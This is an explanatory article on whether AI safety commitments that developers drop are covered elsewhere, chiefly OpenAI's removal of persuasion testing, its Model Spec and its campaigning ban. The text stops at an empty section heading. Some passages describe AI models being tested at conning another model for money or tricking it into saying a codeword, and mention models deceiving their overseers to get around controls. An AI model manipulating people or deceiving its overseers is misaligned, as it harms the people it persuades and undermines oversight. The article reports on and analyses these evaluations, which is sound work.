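# Claims that a dropped AI safety commitment is now covered by other policies or law

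## What it means to say a dropped safety commitment is covered elsewhere

Companies that develop advanced AI publish safety commitments, which state what they will or will not do to limit the harm their systems could cause. These include promises to test a model for dangerous abilities before release and pledges to stay out of certain uses. Many are voluntary, and developers revise them. When a developer deletes one, it sometimes makes a coverage claim, saying that nothing is lost because a usage policy, a newer document or the law already deals with the subject. The main disputes over such claims concern OpenAI's former testing for persuasion, Google's AI Principles, limits on military use, and older pledges that newer documents supposedly preserve.

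A claim that a dropped commitment is covered elsewhere may be fully true, or true only in the sense that both texts mention the same topic. Telling which requires some knowledge of the documents, because they differ considerably in who writes them and whom they bind.

### Four kinds of document

A safety framework is a developer's published set of rules for testing its most capable models for severe risks and acting on the results. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) counts twelve developers with one, including Anthropic (the Responsible Scaling Policy), OpenAI (the Preparedness Framework) and Google DeepMind (the Frontier Safety Framework). Each framework sets capability thresholds, commits the developer to testing whether a model has crossed one, and specifies what happens if it has. Fortune (2025) described OpenAI's framework as dealing with models that might help someone create a biological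 weapon, assist hackers, or improve themselves and escape human control. The developer bound by a framework also writes and revises it.

Usage policies, by contrast, restrict what customers may do with the developer's products, and the developer enforces them itself. In an example from OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024), a shopkeeper asks which shoplifting methods to look out for, and the model should answer even though a thief could use the same answer. OpenAI treats such use as human misuse, which falls under its usage policies and may lead to action against the user's account.

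Model behaviour rules describe how a developer wants its models to respond. OpenAI calls its version the Model Spec. Anthropic trains its Claude models against what it calls a constitution (*SpecEval*, 2025). Developers around the world now publish such documents, though *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) found little independent guidance on how to write them. At OpenAI any employee can propose a change to the Model Spec, and a group drawn from across the company approves the final text.

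It is slightly odd to call these rules binding, since they are addressed to software that may not have learned them. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Spec a target and says the company's models miss it because training lags behind the text, sometimes teaches the wrong thing, and never covers every situation. The rules also vary in force. Users and developers cannot override the hard rules, most of which are prohibitions, but they can override the defaults. Some defaults give way only to an explicit instruction, while the weakest, which OpenAI calls guidelines, give way to context alone. In an example from the February 2025 version of the Spec, a user who asks for a realistic pirate has set aside the guideline against swearing (OpenAI, 2025). The Spec does contain a few promises by OpenAI itself, including that in its own products, such as ChatGPT, it will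 never use system messages (standing instructions that accompany a conversation) to intentionally compromise the model's objectivity.

A developer can lobby against a law but cannot edit it, and regulators and courts enforce it against whomever the statute names. The two most relevant legal regimes now cover safety frameworks themselves. SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has required large developers to publish a framework since January 2026. If they modify it materially, they must publish the new text and a justification within thirty days, as Zhu reports. In the European Union, providers of general-purpose models can show compliance with the EU AI Act by following a 2025 Code of Practice. Its signatories must reassess their frameworks at least once a year, attach a changelog to each update explaining how and why the text changed, and send the update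 to the EU's AI Office within five business days. A developer covered by these rules still chooses much of what goes into its framework, but it can no longer make material changes without disclosing them.

In OpenAI's 2026 account, the Preparedness Framework covers the risks that come with frontier capabilities and the safeguards those risks require, while the Model Spec addresses "a different but complementary question" about how models should behave across a wide range of situations. The usage policies add expectations for the people who use the models. This division doesn't prevent OpenAI from moving a subject from one document to another, but doing so changes the question being addressed, because a rule about how a model should behave doesn't measure what the model can do.

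### The parts of a coverage claim

Developers usually put a coverage claim in a sentence or two, which makes it hard to assess. Written out, it has three parts:

1. The developer has removed commitment C.
2. Document D addresses the same subject as C.
3. Therefore D does the work that C did.

A reader can check the first two by opening the documents, provided that the developer has named D and not just referred to "other policies" in general. Inferring the third from them also requires assuming that two rules on the same subject have the same effect, which is not generally true. For example, a country that abolished its driving tests could truthfully say that it still had speed limits, which also concern road deaths, but speed limits don't test whether people can drive.

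A developer may also defend dropping a commitment by arguing that the risk never merited it. This is easy to confuse with the claim that the commitment is covered elsewhere, but it requires no replacement. The relevant evidence is about the risk, such as how often the harm occurs and how much a new model adds to it, rather than the wording of other policies. A developer may offer both defences, but they should be assessed separately, because otherwise the developer can answer an objection to one by switching to the other. For example, if a critic shows that the usage policy involves no testing, the developer may reply that testing was never necessary. That reply may be right, but it abandons the claim that the usage policy replaced the commitment.

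### Seven points of comparison

What would it take for D to do the work of C? Zhu, whose study concerns revisions of safety frameworks, counts a change to a commitment as material if it alters at least one of six things. They serve equally well for comparing a commitment with its supposed replacement:

- **Scope:** which models, risks or activities the rule takes in.
- **Trigger:** the event or test result that brings the duty into play.
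- **Actor:** who has to do something, including any outside tester.
- **Strength of obligation:** how firmly the wording binds. Zhu ranks "must", "will" and plain statements of present practice at the top, then "intend to" and "aim to", then "may" and "could", and finally mere recommendations.
- **Disclosure:** what the developer reveals, and to whom.
- **Consequence:** what has to follow from a given result.

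Small differences in drafting matter. Zhu reads a list introduced by "including" as part of a rule's scope, so deleting an item changes the rule, whereas a list introduced by "for example" only illustrates it. Zhu considered looking only at strength of wording, the most visible of the six, but decided against it because most of the material changes in the frameworks involved scope, actor or consequence.

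A seventh point to check is who can enforce the replacement and who can revise it. The answer may well stay the same between two versions of one company's framework, but it can change completely when the replacement is a statute or a document that the company rewrites several times a year. OpenAI's latest revision of its Model Spec, in October 2026, illustrates how freely a company can change such a document. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared it with the previous version and found that the basic hierarchy of instructions was intact, but that OpenAI had moved the principle on controlling the side effects of a model's actions from the highest level of authority to one that users can override. Mowshowitz acknowledges that this change may make little practical difference, but OpenAI could make it on its own authority.

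### An invented example

Suppose a developer's safety framework contains this promise: "Before releasing a new model, we will test whether it can write software that could shut down a power grid. We will publish the results. If it can, we will not release it until our safeguards prevent this." A year later, the developer has removed the promise, and a spokesperson says the usage policy covers it. The usage policy reads: "You must not use our products to create malicious software. We may suspend accounts that break this rule."

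| Point | Old promise | Replacement | Does it survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | What a new model can do to a power grid | What customers do with any model, for malicious software of every kind | In part: the range of misuse is wider, but the model's ability drops out |
| Trigger | Every planned release | A breach that the developer notices | No |
| Actor | The developer | The customer | No |
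| Strength | "Will" | "Must not" for customers, "may" for the developer | Only as a duty on customers |
| Disclosure | Published test results | None | No |
| Consequence | No release until safeguards work | Possible suspension of an account | No |
| Enforcement and revision | The developer polices itself and can revise the text, with a published justification where SB 53 applies | The developer polices customers and can revise the text | In part: the developer keeps control, but the SB 53 duty attaches to frameworks |

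The ban is useful because it applies to older models as well as new ones, covers many attacks unrelated to power grids, and gives the developer grounds to remove an attacker. But it works only after release, and only against people the developer catches. It does not reveal beforehand whether the model has the dangerous ability, and a developer who has stopped looking for that ability may not know what sort of misuse to watch for.

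The developer may still run the test internally after dropping its commitment to do so. This is better than dropping the test as well, but outsiders cannot rely on a test that the developer no longer promises to run, and they have no way to learn that it has stopped.

A developer could also point to several replacements at once, such as the usage ban, a behaviour rule against writing such software, and a team that monitors accounts. In fairness, these should be assessed as a set. Together they offer more protection than the ban alone, since a model that refuses the request stops some attackers whose accounts would be suspended too late. But the set still doesn't commit the developer to measuring the model's ability before release, because none of the three measures does.

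### When a coverage claim is sound

Duplication is the simplest case in which a dropped commitment is still fully covered elsewhere. Suppose a company has promised in two documents, in the same words, that outside experts will examine each new model. If it deletes one copy and the other has the same reach and standing, none of the seven points changes, and readers have one page fewer to check. This counts as relocation, although the commitment was already in both places. But relocation doesn't guarantee that a commitment keeps its strength. Zhu also counts a commitment as relocated when it survives only in a section of non-binding recommendations, where it is clearly weaker.

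A law can improve on a pledge. Suppose a developer promised, without further detail, to publish a safety framework, then deleted the promise once SB 53 required publication. If the developer is large enough for the statute to apply, the public has lost nothing, at least in California, and has gained on the seventh point, because the developer could have withdrawn its promise at any time. The other six points still need checking, because a legal duty to publish a framework does not by itself restore a particular test that the framework used to contain.

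A small real example is *AI in America* (2025), a policy paper OpenAI published in January 2025 on what the US government should do about AI. An early draft included the statement that AI models "should aim to be politically unbiased by default", and a new draft omitted it, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI revises policy doc to remove reference to "politically unbiased" AI* (2025), which relayed a report by TechCrunch. Palazzolo (2025) also described the earlier wording in The Information's *OpenAI Starts Its Trump Strategy*. The revised paper's proposals on user preferences cover personalisation, education about AI and the responsibility of users, but not political bias. An OpenAI spokesperson said the edit was meant to "streamline" the document and that other OpenAI documents, including the Model Spec, "make the point on objectivity".

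This coverage claim has all three parts and holds up fairly well. The Model Spec of the time listed "Assume an objective point of view" among its default behaviours, and the deleted sentence had required very little. It was a recommendation about AI models in general, in a paper that the AGORA database of AI policy documents, in its entry *AI in America*, classes as applying mainly to government. It had no trigger beyond "by default", no provision for disclosure and no consequence, and OpenAI could revise it at will. For OpenAI's own models, the Spec was at least as strong on each of these points. The deletion removed the broader statement that everyone's models should be politically unbiased, along with the word "politically".

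The edit drew attention because it came while allies of President-elect Donald Trump, including Elon Musk and David Sacks, were accusing chatbots of censoring conservative views. A wish to streamline does not explain why this sentence in particular was removed. But a claim that other policies or law cover a deleted commitment can be sound whatever the motive for deleting it.

The replacement has since become more demanding. By March 2026, OpenAI had made objectivity one of the defaults that only an explicit instruction can override. The October 2026 Spec keeps this default, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, so a model may take a side when asked but should otherwise approach questions objectively. In October 2025, OpenAI also published the results of a political bias test that used about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with each topic approached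 from five political angles. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) reports that its GPT-5 models scored about 30 percent lower for bias than their predecessors, and that moderate bias still appeared when prompts were emotionally charged. The deleted sentence had not provided for testing or for publishing results, and OpenAI, which chose to do both, remains free to stop.

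## What OpenAI's persuasion category required and why it was removed

OpenAI's removal of persuasion from its safety framework is a harder case than the deleted sentence on political bias, because the old commitment required much more. From December 2023 to April 2025, OpenAI committed to measuring how well its most capable models could change people's minds and to holding back any model that was too persuasive. It then dropped the category and said it would handle persuasion by other means.

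### The category and its four levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) named four kinds of risk for the company to track: cyberattacks, weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), model autonomy, and persuasion. It covered catastrophes, meaning hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage or "the severe harm or death of many individuals". OpenAI called its list an attempt at the minimal set of "tripwires" for any catastrophe it could reasonably envision, so it evidently thought some catastrophes would involve persuasion. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently written that he expected superhuman persuasion well before superhuman general intelligence, according to The Decoder's *How OpenAI aims to prevent catastrophic AI risks*.

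OpenAI graded models by the kind of human persuasion they could replace. A polished podcast or a one-to-one conversation with a campaigner takes a lot of human work, but a model that reached the same standard could produce either at almost no cost. The category covered conversations as well as fixed text, and included tests of deception and social engineering (tricking people into giving away secrets or access).

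| Level | What the model's content can do | Why OpenAI drew the line there | What OpenAI could not do if the risk stayed at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Persuade about as well as "a low-quality article" | Such articles are common and have little impact | No restriction |
| Medium | Match "typical human-written content", such as an op-ed in a reputable paper or a talk with a randomly chosen person | Like hiring a large, cheap and moderately skilled workforce for politics, marketing or scams | No restriction |
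| High | Match "a country-wide change agent" | Could dramatically affect elections | Release the model |
| Critical | "Convince almost anyone to take action" on a belief that runs against their natural interest | A weapon for controlling nation-states, extracting secrets and interfering with democracy | Release the model or develop it further, except to make it safer |

OpenAI was to give each model two ratings. The first was for the worst the model could do without safeguards, when given prompts or extra training tailored to the misuse in question. The second was for the model with its safeguards, and it determined whether OpenAI could release the model or continue developing it. If the first rating was high, OpenAI also had to tighten its security so that nobody could steal the model and run it without the safeguards.

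OpenAI used persuasion as its first worked example of the procedure. In the example, the testing team reports that a newly trained model has reached "high" risk. The chair of the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel, accepts the evidence, which stops the release and triggers security measures against groups likely to steal the model, including foreign disinformation groups. Staff then propose safeguards and OpenAI's leadership approves them, though the board may overrule that decision. OpenAI releases the model only after repeated tests show that the safeguards have reduced the risk to medium. An outside audit must also show this if OpenAI can find a qualified auditor.

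The commitment had weaknesses. OpenAI described its own thresholds as speculative, and its leadership could make decisions without the advisory group. The beta let the board see the results and let staff see them with some redactions, but it did not specify what the public would see. Even so, the commitment included a trigger, a responsible team and a consequence, which is more than many voluntary pledges do.

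### What the tests found

OpenAI published its ratings in system cards, the safety reports that accompany its models. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes separate experiments on text and voice. For text, participants read political articles written by GPT-4o or talked to a GPT-4o chatbot, and OpenAI compared the effect on their opinions with the effect of articles by professional writers. The AI material was no more persuasive overall, but it was more persuasive in three of twelve cases. This put GPT-4o just inside the medium rating under thresholds OpenAI had registered in advance.

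The voice experiment had over 3,800 participants, all in US states without a close Senate race, and measured changes in their hypothetical party preferences. GPT-4o's audio clips had 78 percent of the effect of clips recorded by people, and its spoken conversations had 65 percent of the effect of conversations with a person. A week later the effects were close to zero (0.8 percent for conversations and -0.72 percent for clips). OpenAI rated the persuasion risk from voice as low. A model's overall rating was that of its riskiest category, so the marginal result for text made GPT-4o a medium-risk model, although it had scored low in the other three categories.

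By early 2025 OpenAI was using a different set of tests. OpenAI's *o3-mini system card*, for a small reasoning model released in January of that year, describes four:

- ChangeMyView takes its name from a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. Models wrote replies to real posts, and human graders scored these and persuasive human replies from 1 to 5, giving 3,000 evaluations.
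- In a side-by-side test of political persuasion, people chose the more convincing of two short social media messages written by different models.
- In MakeMePay, the model played a con artist trying to get a payment out of GPT-4o, which played someone who had just received $100. OpenAI ran each pairing 1,000 times.
- In MakeMeSay, the model had to get GPT-4o to say a secret codeword without realising what was going on.

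GPT-4o, o1 (OpenAI's earlier and larger reasoning model) and o3-mini all scored between the 80th and 90th percentiles on ChangeMyView, meaning that graders would prefer a reply from one of these models to a randomly chosen human reply roughly 80 to 90 percent of the time. OpenAI counted only scores well above the 95th percentile as clearly superhuman. In the side-by-side test, o1 did better than GPT-4o, with a win rate of 53.3 percent, and GPT-4o did better than o3-mini.

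The results of the two games were more striking. Without its safeguards, o3-mini obtained a payment in 79 percent of conversations, but only 9 percent of the available money, and it won the codeword game 73 percent of the time. OpenAI's *Deep research system card*, from February 2025, covers an agent that browses the web and writes long reports. The agent scored in the same range as the other models on ChangeMyView, but it obtained payments only 36 percent of the time and won the codeword game only 24 percent of the time. GPT-4.5, released soon afterwards, obtained payments 57 percent of the time, according to Vellum's *GPT-4.5 is here*, and won the codeword game 72 percent of the time, according to the software developer Vincent Schmalbach.

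The results of the games are hard to interpret. The victim was always another AI model, and a con that works on GPT-4o may not work on a person. OpenAI had suggested in the o3-mini card that more intelligent models do better at the codeword game, yet deep research did far worse at it than o3-mini, despite being much better at difficult hacking challenges. ChangeMyView used human graders, but they scored the quality of an argument, not whether it changed their own minds. Of all these experiments, only the ones on GPT-4o measured whether people's opinions changed.

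OpenAI rated o3-mini and deep research medium for persuasion and gave o1 a medium rating overall. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 system card* also rates persuasion medium. The category therefore stopped none of these releases, but it did have some effect. The o3-mini card lists steps OpenAI took in response to its medium ratings, including a new way of refusing political persuasion tasks, closer monitoring, and targeted investigations of influence operations (covert campaigns to sway public opinion). OpenAI later cited such investigations as one reason the category was unnecessary, but when it released o3-mini, the test results were one of its reasons for stepping them up.

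OpenAI already had doubts about the tests, and said in the deep research system card that it was reconsidering its approach. It wrote that real-world persuasion also depends on how someone personalises the content, how widely they distribute it and how often people see it. The influence operations it had caught often relied on repeated exposure or emotional reliance, and testing a single well-argued reply measures neither. It also thought deep research was too slow and expensive for a mass campaign, however good its arguments were.

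In an early version of the card, quoted in Tech.co's *What Is OpenAI's New Deep Research Feature?*, OpenAI said that it would offer the model only in ChatGPT while it reconsidered its approach to persuasion. It would not offer the model through its API, which lets developers build a model into their own software. OpenAI later said that this wording was a mistake and that its work on persuasion was separate from its decision about the API, according to an update to TechCrunch's *Why OpenAI isn't bringing deep research to its API just yet*. If the original wording had stood, it would have been the clearest case of concern about persuasion limiting a release.

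### The five criteria

On 15 April 2025 OpenAI replaced the beta with a second version. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) keeps the idea of testing models in a few named areas, now called Tracked Categories, but admits an area only if its risk meets all five of these criteria:

1. Plausible: there is an identifiable causal path from the capability to a severe harm.
2. Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
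3. Severe: the harm would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars.
4. Net new: nobody could bring about the same outcome, at the same scale or cost, with the tools available in about 2021.
5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or there is no feasible way to put it right.

The three areas that qualified were biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI wrote that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion", but did not say which of the five criteria they fail.

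OpenAI's sentence refers back to the definition of severe harm, which suggests the third criterion. A manipulated election is serious, but it does not in itself kill thousands of people, and OpenAI's account of high persuasion in the beta covered only elections and democracy. The argument is weaker for the critical level, because a model that really was a weapon for controlling nation-states could easily lead to thousands of deaths. OpenAI also accepts a fairly indirect path to harm elsewhere in the same document, where it tracks self-improvement because a rapid acceleration in AI could have "hard-to-predict severely harmful consequences".

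The severity threshold also hardly changed. Both versions use the same order of magnitude for economic damage, and the beta's "many individuals" became "thousands" in the new version. If persuasion falls short of the new definition, it probably fell short of the old one too. OpenAI may have had good reasons to change its assessment of the risk, but it does not give them in the framework.

Persuasion seems to meet the fourth criterion, since OpenAI counts an outcome as new if AI makes it possible at a scale or cost that was not feasible before. The original worry about persuasive models was that they could mass-produce persuasive content cheaply.

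The fifth criterion, which OpenAI adapted in part from a framework by Meta, is the one critics have attacked. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz could find no other technical ground for excluding persuasion. He grants that a framework for catastrophes can reasonably leave out harms that people can deal with after they start. False beliefs seem to fit, because they spread gradually and people can be talked out of them, but he objects that people convinced by a strongly persuasive model would not want to undo the result. The model could also convince them that it was not especially persuasive. He thinks this problem begins well below the critical level.

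That is a good objection to calling all persuasion reversible, though it assumes a degree of persuasive power that no model had come near in OpenAI's published tests at the time. OpenAI could answer that it will act when models get closer, but the persuasion tests were its way of detecting that.

OpenAI's best case rests on the remaining criterion, measurability. It had said in February that its tests missed much of what makes persuasion work in the real world, and a test that misses personalisation and repeated exposure can hardly "closely track" the potential for severe harm. Since a risk has to meet all five criteria, failing this one would be enough to keep persuasion out of the Tracked Categories.

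### The case for a narrow framework

There is also an argument for removal that does not depend on the exact wording of the criteria. Staff, testing time and senior people's attention are limited, so a framework meant to prevent catastrophes works better if it covers only catastrophic risks. OpenAI makes this point in a footnote, saying that it set a high bar so that the most severe risks would get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety work deals with many lesser harms.

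The GPT-4o rating shows how a broader list of risk categories can produce an overall rating that reveals very little about a model. The riskiest category set the overall score, so three good results out of twelve on persuasion made GPT-4o "medium risk". o3-mini later got the same overall rating, partly for helping experts plan the reproduction of a known biological threat.

Persuasion is also awkward to forbid. An AI safety researcher who spoke anonymously to Goldman and Kahn (2025) for *OpenAI updated its safety framework* thought it reasonable to deal with malicious persuasion through the terms of service, because the risk is more amorphous than a weapons attack and difficult to assess before release. Goldman and Kahn also mention research from Cornell and MIT in which conversations with chatbots led people to question conspiracy theories. The same ability could help a model spread such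 theories, so a developer can't tell from a high persuasion score whether the model will do harm. This is also true of skill in biology or hacking, both of which OpenAI tracks, but it is much easier to specify which biological tasks a model should refuse than which ordinary arguments it should refuse to make.

Others thought OpenAI had drawn the boundary in the wrong place. Courtney Radsch, a senior fellow at Brookings and other institutions, told Goldman and Kahn that the decision ignored context, since persuasion may be "existentially dangerous" to children, to people who know little about AI, or in authoritarian states. Her point about children is serious, but it is an argument for protecting particular groups, which a threshold of thousands of deaths was not designed to do. Oren Etzioni, the founder of an organisation that fights AI-manipulated content, called the downgrade a mistake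 "given the increasing persuasive power of LLMs" and wondered whether OpenAI was simply chasing revenue. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried about a trend of companies giving a risk lower priority just as their systems approach it. The published results neither confirm nor rule this out for persuasion, because models had reached the medium level but the next threshold was much higher.

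Persuasion may have lost less by leaving the framework than the category's defenders assume. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) compares the framework's second version with the 24 risk categories in a repository compiled at MIT and finds that OpenAI gives priority to evaluating only three. According to the paper, OpenAI requests tests even in those three areas but does not strictly require them, and the chief executive can decide whether they happen at all. If that is right, being a Tracked Category guarantees less than it seems to. OpenAI still states that it will test every covered model in the Tracked Categories and publish information about the results, but neither commitment applies to persuasion any longer.

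The argument for a narrow framework also supports a smaller change than the one OpenAI made. The second version removed the low and medium levels from every category on the grounds that they had no operational role. OpenAI could have done the same for persuasion and kept the high and critical levels, which cover the kind of danger a catastrophe framework is meant to address. Mowshowitz takes a similar position. He agrees that other teams and society at large should deal with medium persuasion risks, but not that OpenAI can hand over the high and critical ones.

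### Why persuasion did not become a Research Category

The second version has Research Categories for risks that do not meet the five criteria. OpenAI defines these as capabilities that "have the potential to cause or contribute to severe harm" and need more work. In these areas, it promises to develop its account of how the harm could happen, improve its measurements, and share summaries of the findings where feasible. Placing a capability in a Research Category does not by itself block a release.

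OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological risk there from the Tracked Categories. It explained that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, and that building a weapon requires materials and equipment that are very hard to get. It still kept the subject under review and committed to consulting the US government. OpenAI also moved some of the risks formerly grouped under model autonomy, because it thought it did not yet understand them well enough.

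Persuasion would seem to qualify on similar grounds, since OpenAI had just said that it needed better ways to assess it, and Research Categories exist to develop them. Persuasion's failure to meet the criteria for tracking therefore does not explain why OpenAI left it out of the Research Categories too. To justify that, OpenAI would have to hold either that persuasion could not even contribute to severe harm, which is a much stronger claim, or that its other work on the subject made a Research Category unnecessary. OpenAI does not say which in the framework. Mowshowitz could accept the demotion of nuclear risk but was "definitely not okay with" the complete removal of persuasion. He had thought its inclusion one of the best features of the first version because other developers' frameworks lacked it.

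Some of the persuasion category remains. Deception and social engineering belonged to it in the beta, and both reappear among the Research Categories. Long-range Autonomy, the ability to carry out something like a cyberattack without human direction, includes successful social engineering "when needed". Undermining Safeguards includes deception by a model trying to get around the controls placed on it. The two categories cover a model that tricks people during an attack or deceives its overseers, but not one that changes the political views of many people because someone asked it to.

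### Two separate arguments

OpenAI's explanation thus contains two arguments. One is that persuasion does not meet the criteria. The other is a coverage claim, and it is the only one that OpenAI spelled out for persuasion when it announced the change. In OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) the company wrote that persuasion risks "will be handled outside the Preparedness Framework". Between them, the announcement and the framework name these destinations:

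- the Model Spec, under which OpenAI says it prohibits the use of its products to manipulate political views, and safeguards to back this up
- restrictions on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying
- investigations of misuse, including work to detect and disrupt influence operations
- continued study of how models persuade and form relationships with people, including the effects on emotional well-being
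- work with others on showing where digital content comes from, through the standards group C2PA and support for state legislation in Florida and California

The two arguments are independent. If persuasion cannot cause severe harm as OpenAI defines it, it does not belong in the framework, whatever other policies OpenAI has. Even if persuasion could cause such harm, OpenAI could drop the category without loss as long as the listed measures do everything the category did.

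They are connected in one respect, though, because the first determines how much the second has to do. If the worst persuasive models can do is produce scams and propaganda that people can expose and correct, then rules and investigations that work mainly after release may be adequate. If a model might one day reach the level OpenAI used to call critical, the replacement would need a way to detect this beforehand and stop the release.

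In an early reaction, Shyam Krishna, who leads research on AI policy at RAND Europe, told Goldman and Kahn that OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a matter for society and regulators, or might fold it into its existing rules on model development and use. He added that it remained to be seen how this would work in politics. Goldman and Kahn reported that OpenAI would stop assessing models for this risk before release, which goes a little beyond the framework's wording. OpenAI said it would keep studying persuasive capabilities, but it dropped its promise to test each covered model against a threshold and act on the result.

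OpenAI also argued that many of the challenges of AI persuasion "require solutions at a systemic or societal level". This is plausible for propaganda and fake images, and labels that show a picture's origin could well help. But Mowshowitz replies that even with warning, society could not cope with a model able to talk almost anyone into acting against their own interests, and OpenAI would have the first chance to find out that it had built one.

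## Whether OpenAI's other rules replace persuasion testing

OpenAI controls three of the measures it said would address persuasion: the Model Spec, the usage policy's limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. All three concern how people use a model, whereas the persuasion category concerned its capabilities. That difference doesn't show whether the public lost anything, because rules on use might prevent the same harms, and might do so better than tests OpenAI had come to distrust.

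### The Model Spec's rule on political manipulation

The first Model Spec, from May 2024, contained no rule against political targeting. The closest it came, according to *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, was the default "Don't try to change anyone's mind". OpenAI had a firm rule against political targeting by February 2025, two months before it dropped the persuasion category. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists this rule among the "platform" rules, which outranked any developer or user request.

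The 27 October version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) puts the rule at the top level, which OpenAI had renamed "root". The model must not provide advice, instructions or content "specifically designed to manipulate the political views of specific individuals or demographic groups". OpenAI's examples include an advertisement that plays on young Americans' fears about the Chinese Communist Party, and a letter meant to convince 32-year-old Black men to support abortion bans.

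The rule depends on targeting, so it permits a lot of persuasion. If a user asks for a persuasive speech in favour of Candidate X, the model should write one if it addresses a broad audience. If a user asks for a letter that plays on a neighbour's insecurities, the model should refuse and offer to write one without the personal angle. In a harder example, a 41-year-old father of two is thinking of voting for Candidate X and asks the model to change his view. OpenAI wants the model to give him relevant information and the general case for the other candidate, but not an argument tailored to him. Otherwise anyone could get round the rule by pretending to be the person they wanted to manipulate.

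The rule also applies regardless of how persuasive the model is. It allows a campaign speech for a broad audience whether the model writes like an average columnist or could sway a whole country. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which announced the February 2025 version, describes the section on limits as "comprehensive", covering every reason the company wants its models to refuse. So if a request to persuade falls outside this rule and the other prohibitions, the model should help. Under the old category, OpenAI could not have released a model at the "high" level for either broad or narrow audiences.

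OpenAI explains the rule by saying it is being cautious "as our models' persuasion capabilities advance", but six months earlier it had withdrawn its promise to test those capabilities. It also says it is looking for ways to let its models engage with more political content. That may be a good idea, but outsiders could judge it more easily if OpenAI still had to publish a persuasion rating.

Models also do not reliably follow the rule. *SpecEval*, an outside audit of 16 models from six developers, found that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 79 percent on average against OpenAI's own specification, but lower on avoiding political manipulation. OpenAI's models did better at presenting varied political opinions.

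On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. At least one promise about manipulation remained. In the "red lines" that apply to every deployment of its models, OpenAI had said it would not allow their use for "targeted or scaled exclusion, manipulation" or for eroding participation in civic processes, and Mowshowitz found the red lines unchanged.

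The specific rule on political targeting probably survived as well, though the evidence is indirect. According to the changelog cited in KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), OpenAI cut most of its detailed guidance on style, which would not include a root-level prohibition. Mowshowitz judged the old and new versions similar in practice, and he singled out the demotion of the principle on side effects. If OpenAI did remove the rule, the red line would only partly make up for it, because it states what the company will allow, in an overview written mainly for human readers, and doesn't tell a model how to answer a request for a letter to John.

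Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the new version also adds defaults on supporting human agency, including helping users reach their own understanding and decisions. These defaults address something the persuasion category didn't, a model that steers people in ordinary conversation without anyone misusing it. But as defaults, they offer less protection against a customer who sets out to build a persuasive chatbot.

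### The ban on political campaigning

OpenAI's usage policy prohibits political campaigning, lobbying, election interference and "demobilization", meaning efforts to discourage people from voting. OpenAI's help page *Political Campaigning Restrictions* defines campaigning as generating or distributing "scaled campaign messaging" that advocates, directly or by implication, for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. The definition is narrow because a literal ban on campaigning could stop a candidate's treasurer from using ChatGPT on a spreadsheet. The restriction applies to all users, including people with no official role in a campaign.

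| OpenAI permits | OpenAI prohibits |
|---|---|
| Drafting or editing a speech, script or talking points that a person will deliver | Producing campaign emails, texts, robocalls or social media posts at scale |
| Brainstorming slogans and themes that a person will deliver | Writing messages for individual voters or segments of voters for distribution, even if a person reviews them first |
| Summarising polls and research for internal use | Working out which voter or donor should receive which message |
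| Analysing data for budgets, operations and policy | Running a campaign chatbot that talks to the public |
| Coding, cybersecurity, accessibility and compliance work | Inventing endorsements, testimonials or letters from voters |

The campaigning ban covers misuse that a rule about model behaviour can't easily prevent, because a model that writes one persuasive message usually has no information about whether the user will send it to a friend or to a million voters. OpenAI recognises this problem in the Model Spec when discussing spam and scams, and says it deals with such misuse mainly "at a system level". The ban likewise lets OpenAI act on an account's pattern of activity when no single reply would look wrong.

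The campaigning ban also addresses one of the fears behind the persuasion category, that a model could serve as a large and cheap workforce for political campaigns. The category placed that risk at its medium level, which carried no restriction on release. The ban therefore offers more protection than the category did against mass-produced propaganda from models of moderate ability.

The ban has a large gap for more persuasive models. It allows a politician to deliver a speech drafted by the model to millions of people, however persuasive the speech is, because a person is speaking. The old "high" level described a model that could match a "country-wide change agent", and such a model could have great influence through a human speaker, even though OpenAI can reasonably say that politicians have always had speechwriters.

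The definition also leaves out political causes and commercial persuasion. Messages about immigration or taxation that mention no candidate, party or ballot measure are not obviously campaigning, even by implication, although some would count as lobbying or election interference.

A breach "can result in account restrictions or other penalties", so customers must follow the rules, but OpenAI can choose whether to enforce them. The company describes the rules as a way to give the public, civil society and governments more time to adapt to AI, which suggests that it doesn't regard the rules as permanent.

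There is little independent evidence about enforcement. The help page doesn't include the number of accounts OpenAI has penalised. *SpecEval* tested models' responses, not whether OpenAI notices when a customer uses those models to run a campaign. To test that, an outsider would have to break the rules on a realistic scale and see whether OpenAI responded.

OpenAI's rules still leave room for political persuasion. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), researchers instructed models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, to persuade people to adopt a chosen position on British political issues, and both OpenAI models shifted opinions. A customer could therefore get effective political persuasion from OpenAI's models simply by asking for it. The study is not clear evidence that OpenAI failed to enforce its rules, because persuading research participants about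 an issue is not campaigning for a candidate.

### Investigations of influence operations

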